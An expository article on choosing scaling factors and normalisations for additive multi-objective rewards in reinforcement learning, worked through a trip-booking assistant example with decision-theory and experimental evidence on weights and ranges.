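# Learning scaling factors for additive rewards whose parts measure different things

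## What scaling factors do in an additive reward

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and a trajectory is one complete course of its behaviour. A reward function turns what happens along a trajectory into a number, and training adjusts the policy to make the average reward as high as possible. The reward therefore has to account for everything the designer wants from the agent.

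Designers usually want several things at once, and the simplest way to get them into one number is to add them up:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is a subreward, a part of the reward that the designer computes from a single metric. A metric is a quantity with its own unit, such as rating points, minutes or tokens. Each w is a scaling factor, a constant that multiplies a subreward in its original unit. It has a minus sign in front if the designer wants less of the quantity. A reward of this form is an additive reward.

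Such rewards are common. For a car journey, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) lists trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, peak acceleration in metres per second squared and a passenger satisfaction score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language-model agents, starts from a sum that rewards correctness and grounding in evidence, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models on several rewards, describes the weighted sum as common practice.

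### Three ways to book a trip

Take an assistant that books trips. Customers rate each booking on a five-point scale, and the system logs how many minutes the booking took. Suppose the assistant can behave in three ways. Under A it asks many questions and compares many offers, under B it asks a few, and under C it books the first offer that fits. The designer sets

R = satisfaction − λ·minutes

where λ (lambda) is the scaling factor on time. Satisfaction has a scaling factor of 1.

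| Behaviour | Satisfaction | Minutes | R at λ = 0.05 | R at λ = 0.2 | R at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 6 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3 | 2.85 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Moving from A to B loses half a rating point and saves six minutes, so it raises the reward when 6λ is more than 0.5, or λ is above 0.083. Moving from B to C loses a whole point and saves three minutes, so it raises the reward when λ is above 0.333. A is therefore best when λ is below 0.083, B when it is between 0.083 and 0.333, and C when it is above 0.333. The measurements are the same throughout, so whether the reward favors a patient assistant or a hasty one depends only on the value someone chose for λ.

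In the example, the designer doesn't need an exact λ, since 0.1 and 0.3 both select B despite differing by a factor of three. A real agent can choose from far more than three behaviours, so the intervals are narrower, but the designer still only needs a λ in the right one.

*Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, describes a working system of almost this form. Its dialogue agents, which help people find hotels, restaurants, televisions or laptops, by default received 20 for a successful dialogue and lost 1 for every turn. If success counts for too much, they explain, the agent may keep irritating habits, such as repeating itself, as long as the dialogue succeeds in the end. If it counts for too little, the agent offers unsuitable solutions before the user has finished explaining what they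 need. In simulated dialogues about laptops, raising the success reward from 20 to 47 increased the success rate from 44.6% to 54.6% and the average length from 7.5 turns to 8.7. For restaurants in Cambridge, their procedure picked a lower value, 14, and success fell from 88.8% to 86.2% while the dialogues became hardly any shorter. They attributed this to a failure of their selection method, and concluded that the right balance depends on the domain.

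Extreme scaling factors produce degenerate behaviour. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports an experiment in which an agent paid penalties for elapsed time and for accelerating backward or forward. When the time penalty had a weight of zero, the agent learned to do nothing, because that avoided the other two penalties. Similarly, a booking designer who gave satisfaction a factor of zero would get an assistant that ends every conversation at once.

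### Only the exchange rates matter

When λ is 0.2, multiplying both scaling factors by ten makes the reward 10·satisfaction − 2·minutes. A scores 21, B 28 and C 24. Every score is ten times larger, but the order is the same, because multiplying two numbers by the same positive constant doesn't change which is larger.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged when outcomes are uncertain. A policy in an uncertain environment amounts to a lottery over trajectories, which is a gamble such as "A with probability 0.7, otherwise C". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that positive rescaling preserves the reward function's ranking of both trajectories and lotteries over them.

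The rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the two factors. This ratio is the exchange rate between the metrics, or how much of one offsets one unit of the other. At λ = 0.2, one minute offsets 0.2 rating points, so one rating point offsets five minutes. As Shi and Knox point out, only the direction of the vector of factors matters, so the designer of a reward with n subrewards has to find n − 1 numbers. The booking designer has to find one, and would have to find two if the reward included a third metric, such as the price of the trip.

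An exchange rate has units, which are a common source of simple mistakes. Here λ is in rating points per minute. If an engineer changes the log to record seconds, the three behaviours take 720, 360 and 180 seconds, and λ has to shrink by a factor of 60, from 0.2 to about 0.0033. If λ stays at 0.2, each second is penalized as much as a minute was before. A then scores −139.5, B −68 and C −33, so the assistant learns to rush even though nobody decided that time was worth more.

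The rule about common rescaling has one practical exception. Some agents choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good it is, multiplied by a fixed constant β. Skalse and colleagues show that such policies depend on the overall size of the reward. With β = 1 and λ = 0.2, such an agent would pick B about 46% of the time. If all the factors are multiplied by ten, it picks B about 98% of the time. Similar behaviour results when the training objective includes a bonus for randomness (an entropy bonus), so a designer who rescales the whole reward has to rescale the bonus with it. The exchange rate still determines which behaviour ranks highest.

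### Why the records do not contain λ

With a million logged bookings, the designer could estimate very accurately what each behaviour achieves. The logs could also rule out some behaviours. One that scored 3.8 and took seven minutes would be worse than B on both measures, so it would earn a lower reward at every positive λ. But A scores higher than B on satisfaction and B takes less time, and more logs would not show which matters more. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) note in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that several objectives give only a partial ordering of policies, and that choosing the best one requires additional information about how to prioritise the objectives.

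A straight line fitted through the three behaviours has a slope of about 0.155 rating points per minute. The slope has the right units for λ, but it only measures how much extra satisfaction this assistant produces per extra minute. It doesn't show whether that satisfaction is worth the time, and a designer who uses 0.155 as λ decides that question without meaning to.

In multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict, public-sector analysts maintain this separation by getting evidence and preferences from different people. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) directs British officials to assess each option's performance from objective evidence or, failing that, from subject-matter experts, who should not express preferences in that role. The preferences come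 from "decision stakeholders".

A reward designer can get λ from three places. Somebody can state it, somebody's behaviour can reveal it (for instance, if customers regularly pay to save time), or it can follow from a further goal that both metrics serve. Suppose the company cares about repeat custom and finds that one more rating point raises the chance of a return visit by ten percentage points, while one more minute lowers it by two. Then λ is 0.2. The company still has to judge that repeat custom is what counts. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that converts commuters' time into lost productivity and pollution into the market price of pollution credits. The exchange rate then changes whenever the price of credits does.

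It is often hard for a person to choose the scaling factors directly. Roijers and colleagues observe that setting weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Some preferences are too vague to quantify, such as how much it matters to lose a beautiful view to a new railway line. Sometimes a committee has to set the weights, and its members want different things. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, add that even a lone designer who knows the task well knows the true reward only implicitly and has to turn intuition into numbers. Designers usually resort to tuning the weights by trial and error, where a change that corrects a robot's behavior in one environment can break it in another.

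### No common unit is not the same as no comparison

Rating points and minutes are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement. The philosopher Chang (2013) recommends this sense of the word in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word only for a stronger condition, in which neither of two things is better and they are not equally good either.

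Chang argues that the lack of a common unit does not imply that things cannot be compared. People can rank things without any unit for the difference between them, and they can compare things by an imprecise unit, which gives a rough range instead of an exact figure. A rough range may be all a designer needs. For example, a designer who is sure only that a minute is worth between 0.1 and 0.3 rating points is already committed to choosing B.

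Chang also reports the opposing view that without a common unit there is no rate of substitution between values, and so no general principle of maximising that could guide action. Taken strictly, this would mean that no λ is correct. The best practical reply comes from Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value but hinted that a stipulated currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. λ works like such a currency. The designer only has to fix a rate that gives acceptable choices across the situations the agent will meet, not discover a hidden quantity that minutes and ratings share. That seems adequate for waiting times. It is much harder to accept for a metric such as injuries, where a sum may be the wrong form altogether because many people would reject the idea that enough of something else makes up for the loss.

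The stronger condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a practical counterpart in a customer who cannot say whether A or B is better, and still cannot say after A gets half a minute faster. A customer who regarded A and B as exactly equal would have to prefer the faster A. This customer therefore does not regard them as equal, and no single λ reproduces the pattern, but a range does. The switching point between A and B is 0.083 when A takes 12 minutes and 0.091 when A takes 11.5 minutes, so a customer whose λ lies somewhere between 0.07 and 0.10 is undecided both times. Philosophers dispute whether cases like this show a real gap in the ordering of values or only vagueness in words like "better", but the designer can work with a range either way.

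### Scaling factors and weights

People often say that they give satisfaction and time "equal weight", which can mean at least two things that lead to different assistants. If it means that both scaling factors are 1, then λ is 1, each minute subtracts as much reward as one rating point adds, and C scores highest by a wide margin. It can also mean that the designer normalises the subrewards, dividing each by its range across the three behaviours, and then multiplies each by one half. The range is 1.5 points for satisfaction and 9 minutes for time, so the scaling factors are 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 and 0.5/9 = 0.056. Their ratio gives λ = 0.167, and B scores highest.

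Strictly, a weight is the number that multiplies a subreward after normalisation. Dividing the weight by the range (or whatever measure of spread the designer used) gives the scaling factor. Many authors call both numbers weights and write both as w, so readers need to check which one is meant. In the documentation for Sinergym, a simulator of building energy use, *Rewards* keeps the two separate. Sinergym's standard reward penalises power consumption and uncomfortable temperatures. The weight ω sets the importance of power against comfort, while two other constants bring the penalties to a similar magnitude and need adjusting from building to building. The scaling factor on power is the product of ω and the constant for power.

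The distinction also explains why people give unreliable answers when asked only how important something is. The question "How important is time?" has no definite answer until somebody says how much time is at stake. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, gives the example of someone choosing from a shortlist of five cars. Price may matter a great deal to them in general, but it should get a low weight if the cars differ by only £200, because a weight reflects both the size of the difference and how much that difference matters.

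### The order of work

Shi and Knox suggest that a designer start by listing everything the task seems to require and asking why each item matters. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and for the booking assistant "ask fewer questions" would become "take less of the customer's time". The designer then chooses a metric for each remaining objective and drops metrics that duplicate one another.

The designer next checks whether the subrewards can sensibly be added. If they can, the designer puts them on scales that people can reason about, obtains the exchange rates from people, behaviour or a further goal, and converts these rates back into scaling factors for the units in the logs. Training the agent on the resulting reward can go wrong even when the factors are right. *GDPO* reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless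 of the weights. So the designer has to check the trained agent's behaviour as well as the formula.

The Government Analysis Function ends its sequence with a sensitivity analysis, which may lead the analyst to revisit the weights. For the booking assistant, this analysis would test how far λ could move from its starting value of 0.2 before a different behaviour earned the highest reward. It could fall to 0.083 or rise to 0.333.

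## Checking that the subrewards can be added

Adding subrewards assumes that a change in one is worth the same regardless of the rest of the outcome. With R = satisfaction − 0.2·minutes, saving five minutes is worth one rating point whether the customer is delighted or furious, and whether or not the booking went through. If the company values the time differently in these cases, no value of λ will make the reward match its preferences. The designer should therefore check that the subrewards can be added before choosing λ.

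Decision theorists have worked out when a sum can represent someone's preferences. The conditions are weaker for outcomes a person is certain to get than for gambles.

### Ranking sure outcomes

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It is additive if it has the form u₁(satisfaction) + u₂(minutes) + …, where each term depends on only one metric.

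An additive utility function requires preferential independence. When two outcomes share the same level of some metric, the preference between them must not depend on that level. Suppose the reward also includes the price of the trip, and a customer is choosing between a 4.5-point booking that takes 12 minutes and a 4.0-point booking that takes 6. If they choose the quicker one when both trips cost $200, they must also choose it when both cost $2,000. A customer who will wait longer for a higher rating when the trip costs more violates this condition. They still prefer high ratings and short waits at every price, so checking each metric on its own would not reveal the violation.

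Debreu's theorem says that with three or more metrics, preferential independence is almost enough to guarantee that the subrewards can be added. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, list the other conditions that one version of the theorem requires. The person must be able to rank every pair of outcomes, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. Enough repeated steps on one metric must add up to any difference on another. It must also be possible to offset a change in one metric exactly by adjusting another.

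With only two metrics, preferential independence requires only that higher ratings are better at any duration and shorter durations are better at any rating. Adding the subrewards then also requires the Thomsen condition. Suppose a customer finds 3 points in 7 minutes as good as 4 points in 12, and 4 points in 2 minutes as good as 5 points in 7. Going from 3 to 4 points makes up for an increase from 7 to 12 minutes, and going from 4 to 5 points makes up for an increase from 2 to 7 minutes. The Thomsen condition requires these trades to combine, so that 3 points in 2 minutes is as good as 5 points in 12.

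A yes-or-no metric such as task success can't be adjusted by just enough to offset one more minute. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that preferential independence alone guarantees that the subrewards can be added only if at least three metrics can be adjusted this finely. Two are enough if the Thomsen condition also holds. In a reward built from satisfaction, minutes and task success, only the first two metrics can be adjusted this finely, so the reward still needs the Thomsen condition.

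### Ranking gambles

Reinforcement learning compares policies by their average reward, so the reward has to rank gambles over trajectories correctly. This is stricter than ranking sure outcomes correctly, as an example in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) shows.

A person might assign a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Adding 2 for health and 1 for wealth gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which ranks the four states in the same order. But no sum can reproduce all of this person's preferences between gambles. Suppose one gamble makes all four states equally likely, and a second gives both goods or neither, each with probability one half. The chance of health is one half in both gambles, and so is the chance of wealth, so every sum gives the gambles the same expected score. The person's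 own utilities average 2 for the first gamble and 2.5 for the second, so the person prefers the second.

Additive independence rules out such cases. It holds when a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each metric separately, not on which levels occur together. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions*, defined independence through indifference between 50–50 gambles. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines it for any number of metrics and proves that, when it holds, utility is a sum of functions of single metrics. The proof doesn't restrict the kind of metric, so it also covers yes-or-no metrics. The idea became a standard part of decision analysis, the subject of a textbook that Raiffa and Keeney (1975) first circulated as a manuscript.

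For the booking assistant, the test is a choice between two coin flips:

| Coin | Heads | Tails | R at λ = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 4.5 points, 3 minutes | 2.5 points, 12 minutes | 3.9 or 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Mixed | 4.5 points, 12 minutes | 2.5 points, 3 minutes | 2.1 or 1.9 | 2.0 |

The averages are equal at every λ, so no λ can represent a designer's clear preference for one coin.

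A company could have a reason to prefer either coin. Over 1,000 bookings, the all-or-nothing coin gives about 500 customers a good result quickly and about 500 a bad one slowly. With the mixed coin, every customer gets either a good result slowly or a bad one quickly. A company that expects to lose customers when everything goes wrong at once would prefer the mixed coin. If good bookings are worth much less when they come late, a company would prefer the all-or-nothing coin. Economists call the metrics substitutes in the first case and complements in the second, where each adds to the value of the other.

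One pair of coins tests only four outcomes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest taking three or four evenly spaced levels of each metric, repeating the test across the grid, and accepting approximate indifference. A single pair is enough if the designer already knows that preferences between gambles on one metric never depend on the level of the other. Under a closely related assumption, *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) replaces the gambles with two trade-off judgements, which may be easier to make reliably.

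We can't tell from the logs whether the subrewards can be added, because ratings and minutes may be strongly correlated in the data even when the company's preferences are additive. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "independent" in other senses. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) splits a reward into parts such that an agent pursuing one part doesn't collect the others. This kind of independence is a property of the environment and has no bearing on whether the parts should be added.

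### Speed that matters only after success

Suppose the company wants completed bookings and wants them fast, but doesn't care how long a failed booking took. The designer writes R = 5·success − 0.2·minutes, where success is 1 or 0. On a difficult request, the assistant can give up after 3 minutes or work for 12 minutes with a 30% chance of success.

Giving up scores −0.6 and trying scores 0.3·5 − 2.4 = −0.9 on average, so training teaches the assistant to give up. But the company values any failure at 0 and a success after 12 minutes at 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, so to the company trying is worth 0.3·2.6 = 0.78 on average. When the subrewards are added, the assistant gives up on every request of this kind that has less than a 36% chance of success, because a quick failure scores higher than a slow one.

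One fix is to add an interaction term, which multiplies the metrics together. For example, R = 5·success − 0.2·success·minutes penalizes time only when the booking succeeds. Abdellaoui and Gonzales give a general form for two metrics, which is the weighted sum plus a constant times the product of its terms. The designer has to find this constant as well as the weights. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes, and setting it to zero gives the plain sum.

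The designer can also condition on success. Bacchus and Grove define conditional additive independence, which holds when metrics pass the test once some other metric is fixed. Satisfaction and minutes might pass among completed bookings even though they fail across all bookings. The designer then uses one λ for completed bookings and another for failures. Trainers of language models do something similar. The λ for failures need not be zero, since a customer whose booking fails quickly has more time to try elsewhere. With either fix, the assistant can't know in minute four which rate applies, so the designer has to apply the time penalty at the end of the trajectory.

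### A tenth minute that costs more than the second

If the coin-flip test passes, the reward can be written as a sum of functions, one for each metric, but those functions may not be linear. With λ = 0.2, every minute subtracts 0.2 points, but customers may hardly notice the second minute and resent the tenth. A penalty of 0.02·minutes² would reflect this by subtracting 0.06 points for the second minute and 0.38 for the tenth.

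The difference matters most when durations vary. Compare an assistant that always takes 6 minutes with one that takes 1 minute half the time and 11 minutes otherwise. Both average 6 minutes, and the straight-line penalty averages 1.2 for both. The squared penalty averages 0.72 for the steady assistant and 1.22 for the erratic one. Both coins in the earlier test would average the same under either penalty, so the designer has to ask separately whether, at equal ratings, a certain 6 minutes is as good as an even chance of 1 or 11.

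If it isn't, the designer can transform the metric before applying the scaling factor. The reward stays additive because the new subreward still depends only on minutes, but λ is now measured in rating points per squared minute. The designer has to square each booking's duration before averaging, because squaring the average gives 36 for both assistants. To apply the penalty during the conversation instead of at the end, the designer can subtract 0.02·(2m − 1) from the reward at minute m, provided the agent can observe how many minutes have passed.

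Transforming minutes or ratings separately can't express an aversion to risk in the total reward. Someone with this aversion might agree with R about every sure booking and still prefer the mixed coin, because a total of 2.1 or 1.9 is safer than one of 3.9 or 0.1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that rewards that depend only on the current state and action can't reproduce a curved transformation of the total reward either. Walker, Litman and colleagues assume additivity in *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, but say that transforming the data or adding interaction terms might help if that assumption fails.

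### Time counted twice

A sum can also have the right form and still penalize the same thing twice. Suppose that customers who receive the same offer rate it 0.1 points lower for each extra minute they wait. If λ is 0.2, a ten-minute delay lowers the reward by 1 point through the rating and 2 points through the time penalty, so the total penalty is 0.3 points per minute.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what λ was supposed to measure. If the 0.2 accounts for things customers never see, such as computing time, 0.3 is the correct total. But if it came from asking customers what a minute is worth to them overall, it already includes the annoyance that lowers their ratings, so the scaling factor should be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

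At these values the error is harmless, since both 0.1 and 0.2 select B. But if customers value a minute at 0.15 points overall, the correct factor is 0.05, which selects A, the slow and thorough assistant. Using 0.15 would select B instead.

The coin-flip test can't detect double counting, because a penalty of 0.3 per minute is as additive as one of 0.2. Ordinary logs may also mislead the designer, since satisfaction rises with time across A, B and C because the slower assistants find better offers. To isolate the effect of waiting, the designer could delay some offers at random and compare the ratings. Then the designer can either reduce λ by the measured effect or ask customers to rate only the trip they were offered. If satisfaction already covers everything that matters about time, the designer can drop the time penalty.

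Double counting is likely whenever one subreward is an overall judgement. For example, Walker and colleagues model user satisfaction as depending on task success and on dialogue costs such as elapsed time. A reward that includes satisfaction along with separate terms for task success and these costs counts both of them twice.

### Metrics discounted at different rates

Many agents discount future reward, counting it for less the later it comes. A weighted sum works smoothly only if all its parts lose value at the same rate. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day.

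Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, playing forever 1.00, and playing today before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. It faces the same calculation every day, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. Something similar could happen to a booking assistant if its time penalty counts immediately but satisfaction counts months later, through repeat custom. The simplest fix is to discount both at the same rate. Pitis also proposes keeping separate rates and giving the agent extra memory, which adds one parameter per objective.

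### Whether values belong on one scale

Some philosophers object to the whole procedure. Joseph Raz held that people who would put a price on a friendship don't understand what friendship is. On such a view, some values can't be traded off against others, and a person has to judge each case individually. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, but Chang distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Chang in calling two things incomparable when no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between them.

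Chang's position is more moderate than Raz's. She holds that people compare things with respect to some further consideration, such as a state's legitimacy. Justice and mercy may have no common measure, but a policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than a parking officer's decision to let one driver off.

The same reasoning leads to an objection to training language models with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody can tell from a helpfulness score of 3 and a harmfulness score of 2 whether to give an answer, but people can see that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it. According to the objection, trainers should collect judgements of how good whole answers are for humanity, because a fixed trade-off between two scores may fail in situations nobody planned for. McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and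 AGI* argues more broadly that incommensurable values may be an obstacle to aligning powerful AI systems with human values.

The objection is right about the fixed trade-off. When an answer helps someone build a bomb, the help is what makes it harmful, not a separate good that enough harm would outweigh, so this looks like another case for an interaction term. But a reward learned from judgements of whole answers also gives each answer a single number, so it still trades help against harm, though at a rate that can vary from case to case.

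Defenders of a common scale can also reply that anyone who chooses consistently already has exchange rates. Choosing A over B implies a λ below 0.083, and choosing C over B implies one above 0.333. Someone who judges case by case might pick A for one trip and C for another, earning 7.5 points and taking 15 minutes in total. Picking B both times would earn 8.0 points and take 12 minutes, which is better on both metrics.

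Pitis makes the reply precise with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that the preferences for each objective and the overall preferences all satisfy the standard axioms for ranking gambles. It also assumes that two gambles rank equally overall whenever they rank equally on every objective. Under these assumptions, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the values for the objectives, with the same weights in every situation.

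The reply is convincing for someone with a complete ranking, but the standard axioms assume that everyone has one. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out that any utility function requires a complete ranking, since one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. They also accept that a diner may have no definite preference between duck and apple pie. A person without a preference will still choose if forced to, but the choice isn't evidence of an exchange rate. The theorem therefore can't refute a philosopher who denies that the ranking is complete.

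The example of the two trips also assumes that a minute matters equally on both. If one customer was planning a honeymoon and the other was about to miss a train, it may be sensible to choose A for the honeymoon and C for the train. The exchange rates then depend on urgency, so the reward must too.

The reply fails in a different way when someone refuses to trade one quantity for any amount of another. A designer might want fewer injuries above all else and use minutes only to break ties. These preferences are complete and consistent, but they violate the axiom of continuity, which rules out infinitely important differences. No finite exchange rate represents them. Skalse and Abate prove that, trivial cases aside, a single reward of the usual kind can't reproduce such a ranking of policies. A very large scaling factor on injuries comes close, but an extra injury can still raise the total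 reward if it saves enough minutes.

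## Putting subrewards with different units on a common scale

Even when subrewards can be added, their numbers differ in size. Normalisation divides each subreward by its spread in a reference set, such as a sample of logged bookings, so that they all vary by similar amounts. People can then discuss weights between 0 and 1 instead of rating points per minute. But normalising also sets an exchange rate between the subrewards, and a designer who never works out that rate may get a different assistant from the one they wanted.

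### From weights to scaling factors

Designers mostly use one of two formulas. Min–max normalisation puts the lowest value in the reference set at 0 and the highest at 1:

normalised value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The z-score counts how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

If satisfaction gets the weight a and time the weight b, min–max normalisation over A, B and C gives

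R = a·(satisfaction − 3)/1.5 − b·(minutes − 3)/9

The two subtracted constants shift every behaviour's score by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking. What remains is a scaling factor of a/1.5 on satisfaction and b/9 on minutes, which is each weight divided by its range. With z-scores, the standard deviation takes the place of the range. In both cases

λ = (b/a) · (spread of satisfaction / spread of minutes)

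With equal weights, λ is 1.5/9 = 0.167 and B wins, as before. The standard deviations across the three behaviours, 0.624 points and 3.742 minutes, happen to have the same ratio, so z-scores give the same λ here. In general the two methods give different values of λ, because a standard deviation depends on how often each behaviour occurs and a range depends only on the extremes.

The subtraction is harmless only if the designer normalises the total for a whole trajectory. Suppose the assistant instead receives a penalty of 1 for each minute. The average penalty per minute is also 1, and subtracting it leaves a penalty of zero, so an hour-long booking is penalised no more than a three-minute one. A designer who gives the reward step by step should divide by the spread of the totals without subtracting the average.

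### A useless option that changes the winner

A fourth behaviour, E, compares offers for 60 minutes and earns a satisfaction of 4.4. A is better on both metrics, so E can't earn the highest reward at any positive λ, but adding E to the reference set still changes which behaviour does. The range of satisfaction stays at 1.5, while the range of minutes grows from 9 to 57, so equal weights now give λ = 1.5/57 = 0.026. A now scores highest at 4.18, followed by B at 3.84 and C at 2.92. As a result, the assistant takes twice as long over each booking as before, even though the company's view of its customers' time hasn't changed.

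| Reference set | Range of satisfaction | Range of minutes | λ at equal weights | Highest reward among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.5 | 9 | 0.167 | B |
| A, B, C, E | 1.5 | 57 | 0.026 | A |
| A, B | 0.5 | 6 | 0.083 | A and B tie |
| B, C | 1.0 | 3 | 0.333 | B and C tie |

Ties like those in the table always occur when the reference set contains two behaviours, each better on one metric, and the metrics have equal weights. Switching between the behaviours gains the full range of one metric and loses the full range of the other, so the gain and loss cancel out.

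Standard deviations are less sensitive to a single extreme booking, but a few such bookings can still distort them. If one booking in 50 is like E and the rest are split equally among A, B and C, z-scores with equal weights give λ = 0.075, and A again ranks first. Dividing by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles would keep λ at 0.167 in this case, but would fail once more than one booking in 20 took an hour.

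Shoppers sometimes behave as if they normalised in this way. In a laboratory experiment, Somerville (2022), *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Participants bought more when price increases widened the range of prices, and Somerville estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option would lead the average participant to pay around 17% more.

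Other choices don't follow this pattern. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025), 1,603 participants ranked four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same throughout, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two were an obviously good contract and an obviously bad one, which widened the range of either pay or effort. The wider range had no detectable effect on how participants ranked the two fixed contracts. When the contracts involved two further kinds of task, participants gave more weight to whichever attribute had the wider range, the reverse of what min–max normalisation does. They also did this under time pressure, even with only two attributes. A designer therefore can't defend the reversal caused by E as a model of how people make trade-offs.

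### Why a weight needs a range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, illustrate the problem with the example of a flat-hunter who values a rent cut from $300 to $280 as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If the $20 covers a tenth of the rent scale and the 10 miles cover half of the distance scale, rent must have five times the weight of distance. If the distance scale runs only from 5 to 15 miles, the same 10 miles cover all of it, and rent must have ten times the weight, even though the flat-hunter's preferences are the same.

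They also derive the correction, which is to multiply a weight by T when its range grows by a factor of T, and then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. For the booking assistant, E multiplies the range of minutes by 57/9 = 6.33, so the weight on time should rise from 0.5 to 0.864. This restores λ to 0.167.

Software can apply this rule automatically, but people who judge the weights themselves mostly don't follow it. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, 24 psychology students weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a gas plant, then weighted them again after one range had changed. In the apartment problem, for instance, yearly break-ins ranged from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The students were told to take ranges into account. Four couldn't follow the procedure. The other 20 gave 40 responses, of which 19 moved the weight in the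 right direction and one was correct.

The required changes were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so the second experiment used a simpler problem with a larger change. Three cars were described by mileage and weight, and mileage was twice as important, with importance weights of 0.667 and 0.333. Then every car's mileage doubled, which makes the correct new importance weights 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer. Another 35 students were told that a change was needed, and 14 of them moved the importance weights the wrong way, though the wording of the instructions may have confused them.

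Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared weights estimated by regression with weights people stated directly as ratios. With both methods, people adjusted their weights too little when attribute ranges changed, but the error was smaller with regression. Their index of range sensitivity, which uses the odds w/(1 − w) of each weight w, is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their results as ranging from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, and gives the same mean for a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler.

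An index of 0.34 would be too low for the booking assistant. After E arrives, the odds on time should rise from 1 to 6.33, but someone with an index of 0.34 would raise them only to 2.81. That gives λ = 0.074, and A would still win. B wins again only if the index exceeds about 0.41.

The wording of the question strongly affects how much people's weights respond to an attribute's range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods. Direct ratings of importance barely responded to the range, with a sensitivity index of 0.12 by Monat's account. The index was 0.62 for swing weights, which compare moves from the worst level to the best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for explicit trade-offs.

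These errors don't always change the decision. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' weights gave a different best option than the correct weights in only three of 40 cases. The danger is greatest when the options barely differ on the metric that people call most important. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars costing $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. Min–max normalisation stretches the $200 gap across the whole price scale, so the cheapest car wins even though the most expensive one is better on everything else. The cheapest car still wins if the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62.

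### Fixing the range in advance

Monat's remedy is for the analyst to ask the buyer which price would be excellent and which terrible, and to use those prices as the ends of the scale instead of taking the range from the available options. If the answers are $12,000 and $20,000, the $200 gap covers a fortieth of the scale, and the best all-round car ranks first.

To test this, Monat asked 42 students and staff at an American university to choose among three similar cars costing about $23,000. With scales based on participants' own extremes and plain importance weights, every participant's scores ranked the best all-round car first and the second car above the cheapest. With swing weights and ranges taken from the three cars, 41 participants' scores ranked the best car first, but six participants' scores ranked the cheapest above the second. A similar experiment on televisions also favored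 Monat's method, and one on guitars found little difference.

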